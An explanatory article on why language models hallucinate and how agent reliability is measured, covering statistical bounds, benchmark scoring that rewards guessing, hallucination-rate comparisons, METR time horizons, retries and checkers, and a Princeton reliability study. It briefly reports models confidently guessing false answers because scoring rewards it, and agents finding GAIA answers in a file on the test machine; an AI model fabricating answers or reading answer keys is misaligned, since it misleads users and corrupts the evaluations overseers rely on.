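Researchers have studied classification errors for decades, and the formula lets them apply that work to hallucination. Some errors happen because a model is bad at a task that has a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The same developer's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so better models can avoid errors like this one. Other errors happen because there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

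For birthdays, with N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound becomes:

error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − (miscalibration)

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once and N is a billion, the two middle terms subtract only about one percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would then give false birthdays at least 19% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the term containing N subtracts 90 points by itself, which makes the bound uninformative.

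Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that every language model must hallucinate. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The bound wouldn't apply to it because its output wouldn't resemble real text. Developers can make a model somewhat more like this program after pre-training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, and Kalai and Vempala regard this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations.

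### Wrong on infinitely many questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion with diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models in some family and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. To make each model wrong about infinitely many questions, they define the correct answer to question 100 as something that differs from the answers of all the first 100 models, and do the same for every other question. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

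The theorem holds for any design and any training data, but it is much weaker than it sounds. The "truth" in the proof is a function that Xu and colleagues built to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think the facts of chemistry or case law follow such a function. The proof also allows exactly one correct output per question, so even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination.

Most importantly, the theorem gives no error rate. A model that failed on one question of every length above a million characters would be wrong infinitely often, but no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, but still argues that the probability of such errors can be negligible.

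### Tests that reward guessing

Since developers can train a model to abstain, the theorems don't explain why finished products still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to train the model to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer with invented details.

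Human ratings can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training then rewards a model more for making up a plausible answer than for expressing uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the instructions. To encourage answers only above a confidence of t, the deduction should be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. (They print 2 as the penalty for this threshold, which must be a slip, since their own formula gives 3.) A model with confidence c can then expect this many points from answering:

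c × 1 − (1 − c) × 3 = 4c − 3

The average score for answering is above zero only if the confidence, c, is above 0.75. At 80% confidence an answer gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6.

Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of being right on each of the other 40. The deduction determines whether guessing pays:

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Score if it always answers | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
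|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

No single deduction for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong guess matters little in a pub quiz but a great deal in a prescription. If the test states the deduction, one model can be best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, developers have to choose a level of caution themselves, and a model that suits one purpose will do badly at another. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, including the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing.

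The incentive is real, but it is hard to tell how much hallucination it explains. Better scoring helps only if the model has some usable signal of its own uncertainty. Research that Kalai and Vempala cite suggests it often does, because token probabilities, the model's internal activity and its answers to follow-up questions can all help identify its hallucinations.

### Looking things up

Abstention only prevents false answers, but retrieval can supply true ones. A program searches a database or the web and adds the documents it finds to the model's input, so the model can copy a fact it never stored. The bound for facts seen once no longer applies, because the fact is now in the input. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built entirely from the training text could help, since a model may not have room to store all of that text.

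But the search may find nothing useful, and in that case a developer who trains for ordinary benchmarks still has a reason to make the model guess. A search also will not correct a miscount of the letters in the user's own question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) add in *AA-Omniscience* that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for example to recognise what an acronym stands for. A model that judges its own limits poorly may also search needlessly and fail to search when it should. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that retrieval had begun to make answers more accurate, though not completely accurate.

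### What a "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well models recall facts without looking them up and whether they abstain when they can't. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas like law, health, business and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the firm tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The firm instructs each model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

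Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate has a different base:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate applies only to questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate therefore gave wrong answers to half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all questions. If it abstained on the other 20%, it attempted 80 of every 100 questions and got a quarter of those wrong, not half.

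The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 30, which is a rate of 50%. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the first model abstained. It still gets 30 wrong but abstains on only 10, so its rate is 75%. A very low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

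Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in late 2025.

### Fewer wrong answers, erratic rates

Published hallucination rates vary widely. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) compared several from Artificial Analysis' chart, ranging from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and argued that very large models don't learn to admit ignorance. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2, but the comparison covers only a few models from different developers. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. That is nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro,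 yet Grok 4's rate was 64%. Another Artificial Analysis ranking, from when GPT-5.5 was a leading model, put Grok 4.20 at only 17%.

The more useful comparison is how often models give wrong answers across the whole test. The table combines accuracy and hallucination rates to work this out for some of the best-known models:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Right answers per wrong one |
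|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 58% | 92% | About 39% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 62% | 51% | About 19% | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% | 6–7 |

The accuracy figures for the last two OpenAI models are estimates from Astra's net score, and the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is estimated from its accuracy and net score of 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version of the test, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the comparison with earlier models probably understates the improvement.

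The most accurate models of late 2025 gave wrong answers to 39–49% of the questions, while the most accurate model a year later gave wrong answers to about 12%. Most of the drop came from greater knowledge. Between Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, the share of questions not answered correctly fell from 61% to 21%, while the hallucination rate hardly changed.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. The share of wrong answers roughly halved, mainly because Astra guessed less often.

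By contrast, hallucination rates rose for a time in Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 had a better net score than Opus 4.8 but a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It got about 1.8 points more right and 1.8 points more wrong than Fable 5, so its net score was the same. The newer model might suit someone who needs every possible answer, but the older one would be better for users who can't check the answers.

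The largest change was at Google. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than other models when it came out but had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon now have rates of 4%, so they answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. The tradeoff is that they leave more questions unanswered. Their net scores are no higher than 64, so they got at most about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

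Differences of a few points between models don't mean much, because published rates vary widely even for a single model. Those for Claude Fable 5 include 48% on arrowtsx.dev, 55% in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* and 63.6% in Artificial Analysis' later comparison with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system also complicates these comparisons by passing some questions to another model for safety reasons, as it did with 9% of the questions when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested Fable 5.

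Developers could also train models to do well on this particular test. Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between scores on its published and unpublished questions across 86 models, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains. A model could still have learned to abstain on short factual questions without becoming equally cautious on other tasks.

OpenAI's own test also shows hallucination falling, but with much lower rates. The company reported a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% during the launch and then changed them back. Both sets of figures show a large improvement. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI had published "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the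 number of questions. The 4.2% therefore can't be compared with Astra's 51% on AA-Omniscience and is a poor guide to how often users will see false statements.

### Invented facts, wrong citations and unfaithful summaries

These tests mostly measure invented facts, which are most common in obscure subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that appear less often in the training text. Reliable answers about very rare concepts are hard to collect in large numbers, so the benchmark uses concepts that don't exist, and it finds that models behave similarly on rare and nonexistent concepts. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and many people consult a model about them because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot an invention. The improvement on AA-Omniscience is encouraging because its questions were meant to be ones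 that only a specialist could answer.

Wrong citations should be easier to prevent. Most published works appear many times in the training text, and a program can look up whether an article or a court case exists, though a person or another model still has to read the source to check that it supports the claim. Citation errors still happen. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting invented cases. In May 2026, Axios reported that the New York Times had found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. Such incidents don't show whether the error rate is rising or falling, because many more people now use the tools.

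An unfaithful summary contradicts or adds to the document the model was given. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason why this must happen, because a developer could compare each summary with its source and discard the unfaithful ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had reduced this kind of error more than it had reduced invented facts. But a summary can also mislead by leaving things out, which a check for invented claims would miss. Axios described a Yale study of medical students in which AI drafts of clinical notes often omitted important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms.

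The measured decline in hallucinations is clearest for recalled facts and much less certain for citations and summaries. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded an AI company, told Axios that fewer hallucinations were little comfort, because developers optimise models for things like speed and user satisfaction rather than truth. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, since a false sentence is easier to overlook in an otherwise excellent answer than in one full of mistakes, and people may check less as models improve.

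### A law, a training choice or a falling cost?

Hallucination is almost statistically unavoidable for a pre-trained model that has to produce statements about obscure facts. Larger training sets may not remove it, because the new text brings new rare facts. How much a finished product hallucinates, though, depends largely on how its developers choose to train it. Google's models went from guessing on most of the questions they couldn't answer to almost never doing so, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 guessed more than its predecessor.

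A more cautious model leaves more questions unanswered, including some that it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule can be used to measure whether this drawback is shrinking. If a right answer earns one point and an unanswered question earns none, a model breaks even when the deduction for a wrong answer equals its number of right answers per wrong one. Grok 4 broke even at a deduction of 1 point, Claude Fable 5.1 at 2.8 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 6 or 7. So users can now rely on unaided answers where an error would do several times as much harm as a right answer does good, at least if their questions resemble these.

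Claude Fable 5.2 would still score below zero with a deduction of 9 points, which suits someone who wants at least 90% confidence. It might do better if the instructions stated the deduction, because it could abstain more often. Gemini 4 Argon would probably stay above zero even without that instruction, since at a hallucination rate of 4% it would only need to get about 30% of the questions right.

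The pessimists Kemp described in 2025 took slow progress on hallucination as a sign that the whole approach was near its limits. That argument is now much weaker for factual questions. Models now store more facts, and some abstain far more often. Either change would reduce false answers even if the other stopped, and retrieval can reduce them further. A reliability plateau is more plausible in work where the model can't look up the answer and has no good signal that it is wrong.

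## Why do small error rates matter so much on long tasks?

On a long task, one early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. An agent that misreads a file name in the third step of a repair may spend the next forty steps on the wrong file, whereas a model that invents a birthday in a quiz gets only that answer wrong. An error rate that would be excellent on a quiz can therefore be too high for long tasks, and an improvement too small to notice on the quiz can make a large difference.

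### Success over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and nobody repairs mistakes:

chance of finishing the task = p^n

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task the agent can do at a required success rate S:

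n = ln S / ln p

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and a user who needs 99% success can trust it with only one step. More encouragingly, each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long. If a benchmark measures single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.9% is therefore a large improvement, even though it looks like a plateau.

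### A half-life for agents

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore used the time a person would need as a stand-in, and assumed that every minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. Success then falls with length in the way a radioactive sample decays:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

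The half-life determines all the other horizons. The 80% horizon is the half-life multiplied by ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. The multiplier is 0.15 for the 90% horizon and one sixty-ninth for the 99% horizon. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Doubling the half-life requires halving the risk of failure per minute. Ord's curve fitted METR's early data reasonably well, even though it has only one adjustable number.

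### What METR has measured

METR's own curve has two. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The extra number, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each agent. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, so it can be any fraction of h, depending on β.

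In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new mix, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range |
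|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The last row is the least certain, because Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that few were left to set an upper limit. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to 11 hours 59 minutes after finding a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent results by up to about a fifth. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the corrected figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single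 task might have changed the original 14.5-hour estimate to eight or 20 hours.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with the February estimate of 12 hours, which would grow to 40 in a little over six months at that rate. In the half-life model, doubling every 3.6 months means the risk of a fatal error per minute of human work falls about tenfold a year.

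Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The same was true of the longest tasks in the old suite, where METR had timed people on only five of the 31. One reason is cost, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour and a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would put their jobs aside for it.

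### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The half-life model's prediction of 0.32 is easy to compare with METR's results. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the original figures for both of GPT-5's horizons. For Opus 4.6, METR's note implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk were constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
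| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 18 minutes | About 15 minutes | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | A little over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

As tasks get longer, success rates fall more gradually than the half-life model predicts, and the mismatch is largest for the newest model, Opus 4.6. With a constant risk of failure, as the half-life model assumes, it would complete about 94% of 70-minute tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. METR's curve puts those rates at roughly 80% and 40%. So Opus 4.6 is less reliable on short tasks than its headline time horizon suggests, though it completes more long tasks than the half-life model predicts.

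A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar and it gets 99.9% of their steps right, while the other half are unfamiliar and it gets 95% right. Across all its tasks, its 50% horizon is about 56 steps and its 80% horizon is about 10, less than a fifth as long, even though errors compound exactly as p^n within every task. Almost all the failures on short tasks come from the unfamiliar half. An employer who could tell the two kinds apart would get far more use out of the agent than its 80% horizon suggests.

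Some of the mismatch comes from the curve METR fits, though. Its formula implies almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be about 0.3, close to Ord's prediction.

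OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks offer a second test that doesn't depend on METR's curve. Tasks of four to eight hours are twice as long as tasks of two to four hours, so if the risk of failure per hour were constant, October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would fall to 0.46², or 21%, on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual figure was 13%. Staff may hand over a long task only when they think it suits an agent, which would raise the success rate on longer tasks. Still, success falls more slowly than constant risk implies in both sets of data, so varied difficulty probably explains much of the gap.

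### How solid is the trend?

Statisticians and amateurs reanalysed METR's data repeatedly in 2026. They mostly confirmed the rate of growth and cast doubt on the individual horizons.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's figures for how long tasks take people. METR treats these times as exact, but they come from a few successful attempts or from someone's estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the error ranges by 14%. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would, for example if METR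 gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the time a task takes a person is a good measure of its difficulty for a machine. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. This is also a problem for the half-life model, since a 30-minute task evidently doesn't carry fifteen times the risk of a two-minute one.

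Their correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era and barely changes the estimates for the strongest ones. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that there could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the old suite stops. A rapid rise through a flat stretch would exaggerate progress, and a steep stretch could look like a plateau.

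The data so far can't rule out a real plateau either. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data up to early 2026, and one that levels off matched the past about as well as the exponential. The levelling curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others reached it between late 2027 and late 2028. The working-week horizon reported in November is too short to tell the curves apart, but a few more doublings would be enough.

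Moss also argued that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length and lower the success rate on a randomly chosen task. For one leading model of late 2025, Moss's approach gave an 80% horizon of about five minutes, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got figures about twice as high as METR's. The difference between the two models' results seems to come from tasks whose human times are only estimates, because Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. The 80% horizon therefore remains uncertain by a factor of more than ten, far more than the 50% horizon.

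### Half the time is not often enough

METR acknowledges that a 50% horizon of some length doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length. Few people would hire an accountant who got only half of the tax returns right. METR also acknowledges that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences and are hard to detect. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because although the agent may need help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

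The obvious remedy is to report a 99% horizon, but no one can measure it yet. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than its whole January suite contained. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, even a flawless agent would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Extrapolating from the existing curves doesn't give a reliable estimate of the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives about ten minutes, and METR's formula gives well under one minute. Neither estimate would be of much use to a hospital deciding whether to let an agent schedule scans unsupervised.

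Horizons seem to be even shorter on real work. Faisal reported that Naam, after adjustments, put the 80% horizon on companies' own research tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimate for Google's model was 41 times as long, and the gap for OpenAI was smaller. These ratios are rough because the estimates themselves involve extrapolation. But even if the ratios were several times too large, a manager who relied on the benchmark would give the agent tasks that were far too long for it.

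### Trying again, voting and checking

The formula p^n assumes that nobody repairs mistakes. Developers have several ways to relax that assumption, and they can be very effective.

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, three independent attempts will all fail only once in a thousand, so a perfect checker that picks out a correct attempt whenever there is one raises success to 99.9%. Without a checker, the developer can take a majority vote. On a question with two possible answers, three independent voters who are each right 90% of the time reach the right answer 97.2% of the time. But voting makes a model that is usually wrong even less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting also requires answers that can match, so it works for sums and diagnoses but not for contract drafts.

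Most checkers are imperfect. Suppose an agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a result, and the checker passes all correct work but also misses a share m of the mistakes. Then:

share of accepted results that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

| Success per try | Checker misses no mistakes | Misses 1 in 10 | Misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% |
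| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% |

More attempts can't improve on these figures. A checker that misses one mistake in ten works well when the agent is usually right, but on a task the agent rarely gets right, nearly half of the answers that pass are wrong. Difficult work therefore needs better checking than easy work, yet it is often the hardest for people to check.

Repeated attempts at the same task also aren't independent. An agent that fails once is likely to fail again, perhaps because it lacks some knowledge or misreads the instructions the same way each time. If attempts were independent and METR's fitted success rates were correct, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in its data should have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

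Retries help only on tasks that a model can sometimes solve. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. With a perfect checker and enough attempts, it could become reliable on up to 14. On the other five, more attempts at the same scale would probably have failed. Majority voting would have helped less, because it fails on any task the model solves in fewer than half its attempts.

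### Repairing errors along the way

An agent has to redo much less work if it checks for errors during a task rather than only at the end. For example, if an agent gets 99% of steps right on a 100-step task and has a perfect check only at the end, it needs about ten full attempts to have a 99% chance of success. If it has a perfect check after each step and can retry a failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99.99%, and it finishes the task 99% of the time with about one extra step of work.

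Agents already correct some of their own errors. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent doing this work sees error messages and failed tests, and it can go back and fix its mistakes. If it fixes nine of every ten, an error rate of 1% per step effectively becomes 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

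The longest tasks that agents have completed are hard to explain without such repair. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step would finish a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Yet Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and converted a large video game to run on a different system. Each project would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but the tasks had precise specifications, which made errors easier to detect. If a compiler mistranslates a test program, for example, the agent writing it can see immediately that something is wrong.

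Agents correct themselves less reliably when they have only their own judgement to go on. In McFadyen and colleagues' medical tests, reconsidering an answer sometimes made it worse. Whether a second look helps seems to depend heavily on new information, such as a test result or a document, and many kinds of office work provide little of it.

Splitting a project into parts can create more chances to check the work. Cotra observes that people can hardly ever divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they nearly always divide a project that takes years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a much larger project, assigning parts to others and keeping the records. The length of the work between two good checks would then matter much more than the total length of the project.

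Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because written tickets don't capture the understanding of the whole project that helps people work on it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. A mistake in the division would also pass every check on the individual parts. For example, two teams could build halves of a payment system that each work but record prices in different currencies.

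## Is reliability improving as fast as capability?

Time horizons can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time it tries them, or whether its stated confidence is lower when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured those properties separately. They found that reliability improved only slightly over about two years. This is the best evidence for a reliability plateau, but it depends a good deal on how they built their overall score.

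### Twelve measures

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling test how systems fail as well as how often. Rabanser and colleagues turned the concerns these industries share into four groups of measures for AI agents.

| Group | Measures | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Repeated runs end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost |
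| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | The success rate holds up when conditions change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Stated confidence is a good guide to success |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | The agent rarely breaks rules, and any violations are minor |

Outcome consistency is the simplest to calculate. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, then:

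outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that solves it half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because people can plan around either.

Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score about 0.5. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that reports 90% confidence loses 0.01 on a task it solves and 0.81 on one it fails.

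Overall reliability is the simple average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

### How the team ran the tests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that most people find conceptually simple but that require web searches, files or code. In τ-bench, the model serves simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the booking database ends up exactly as it should. The team used the 26 τ-bench tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified.

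The team ran every task five times under identical conditions, then again with changes. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitated real users, such as "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The team's software made some tool calls fail and changed details, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record of the run for broken rules.

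According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the final version fixed two problems in an earlier draft. The consistency formula had mistakenly given a task a score of zero whenever even one of its five runs differed from the others, and agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine and in copies online. The main conclusion held after both corrections.

### Consistency

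Consistency improved little. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench was 0.83, which means its five runs disagreed on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. The model can do these tasks, since it succeeded at least once on each, but whether it succeeded for a given customer would depend on luck.

Some of the apparent lack of progress comes from the formula for outcome consistency, which counts repeated failure as consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, because it fails so often. Agents with accuracies between 44% and 71% score 0.55–0.73, and the four most accurate agents score 0.81–0.87. Raising a very inaccurate agent to middling accuracy could therefore lower its consistency. A flat trend over two years could include a dip and a recovery, and further gains in accuracy might then raise consistency faster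 than before.

That can't be the whole explanation, because smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of attempting a task and so vary more from run to run.

Agents also chose similar kinds of action each time but performed them in different orders. Across the 15 agents, scores for the mix of actions ran from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. Varying the order makes an agent harder to audit, though it may not bother someone who only wants a flight changed. Costs varied too, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical one, which would make it very hard to budget for.

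### Predictability

Calibration improved a great deal. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while newer models, especially Claude models, give confidence ratings much closer to their actual success rates.

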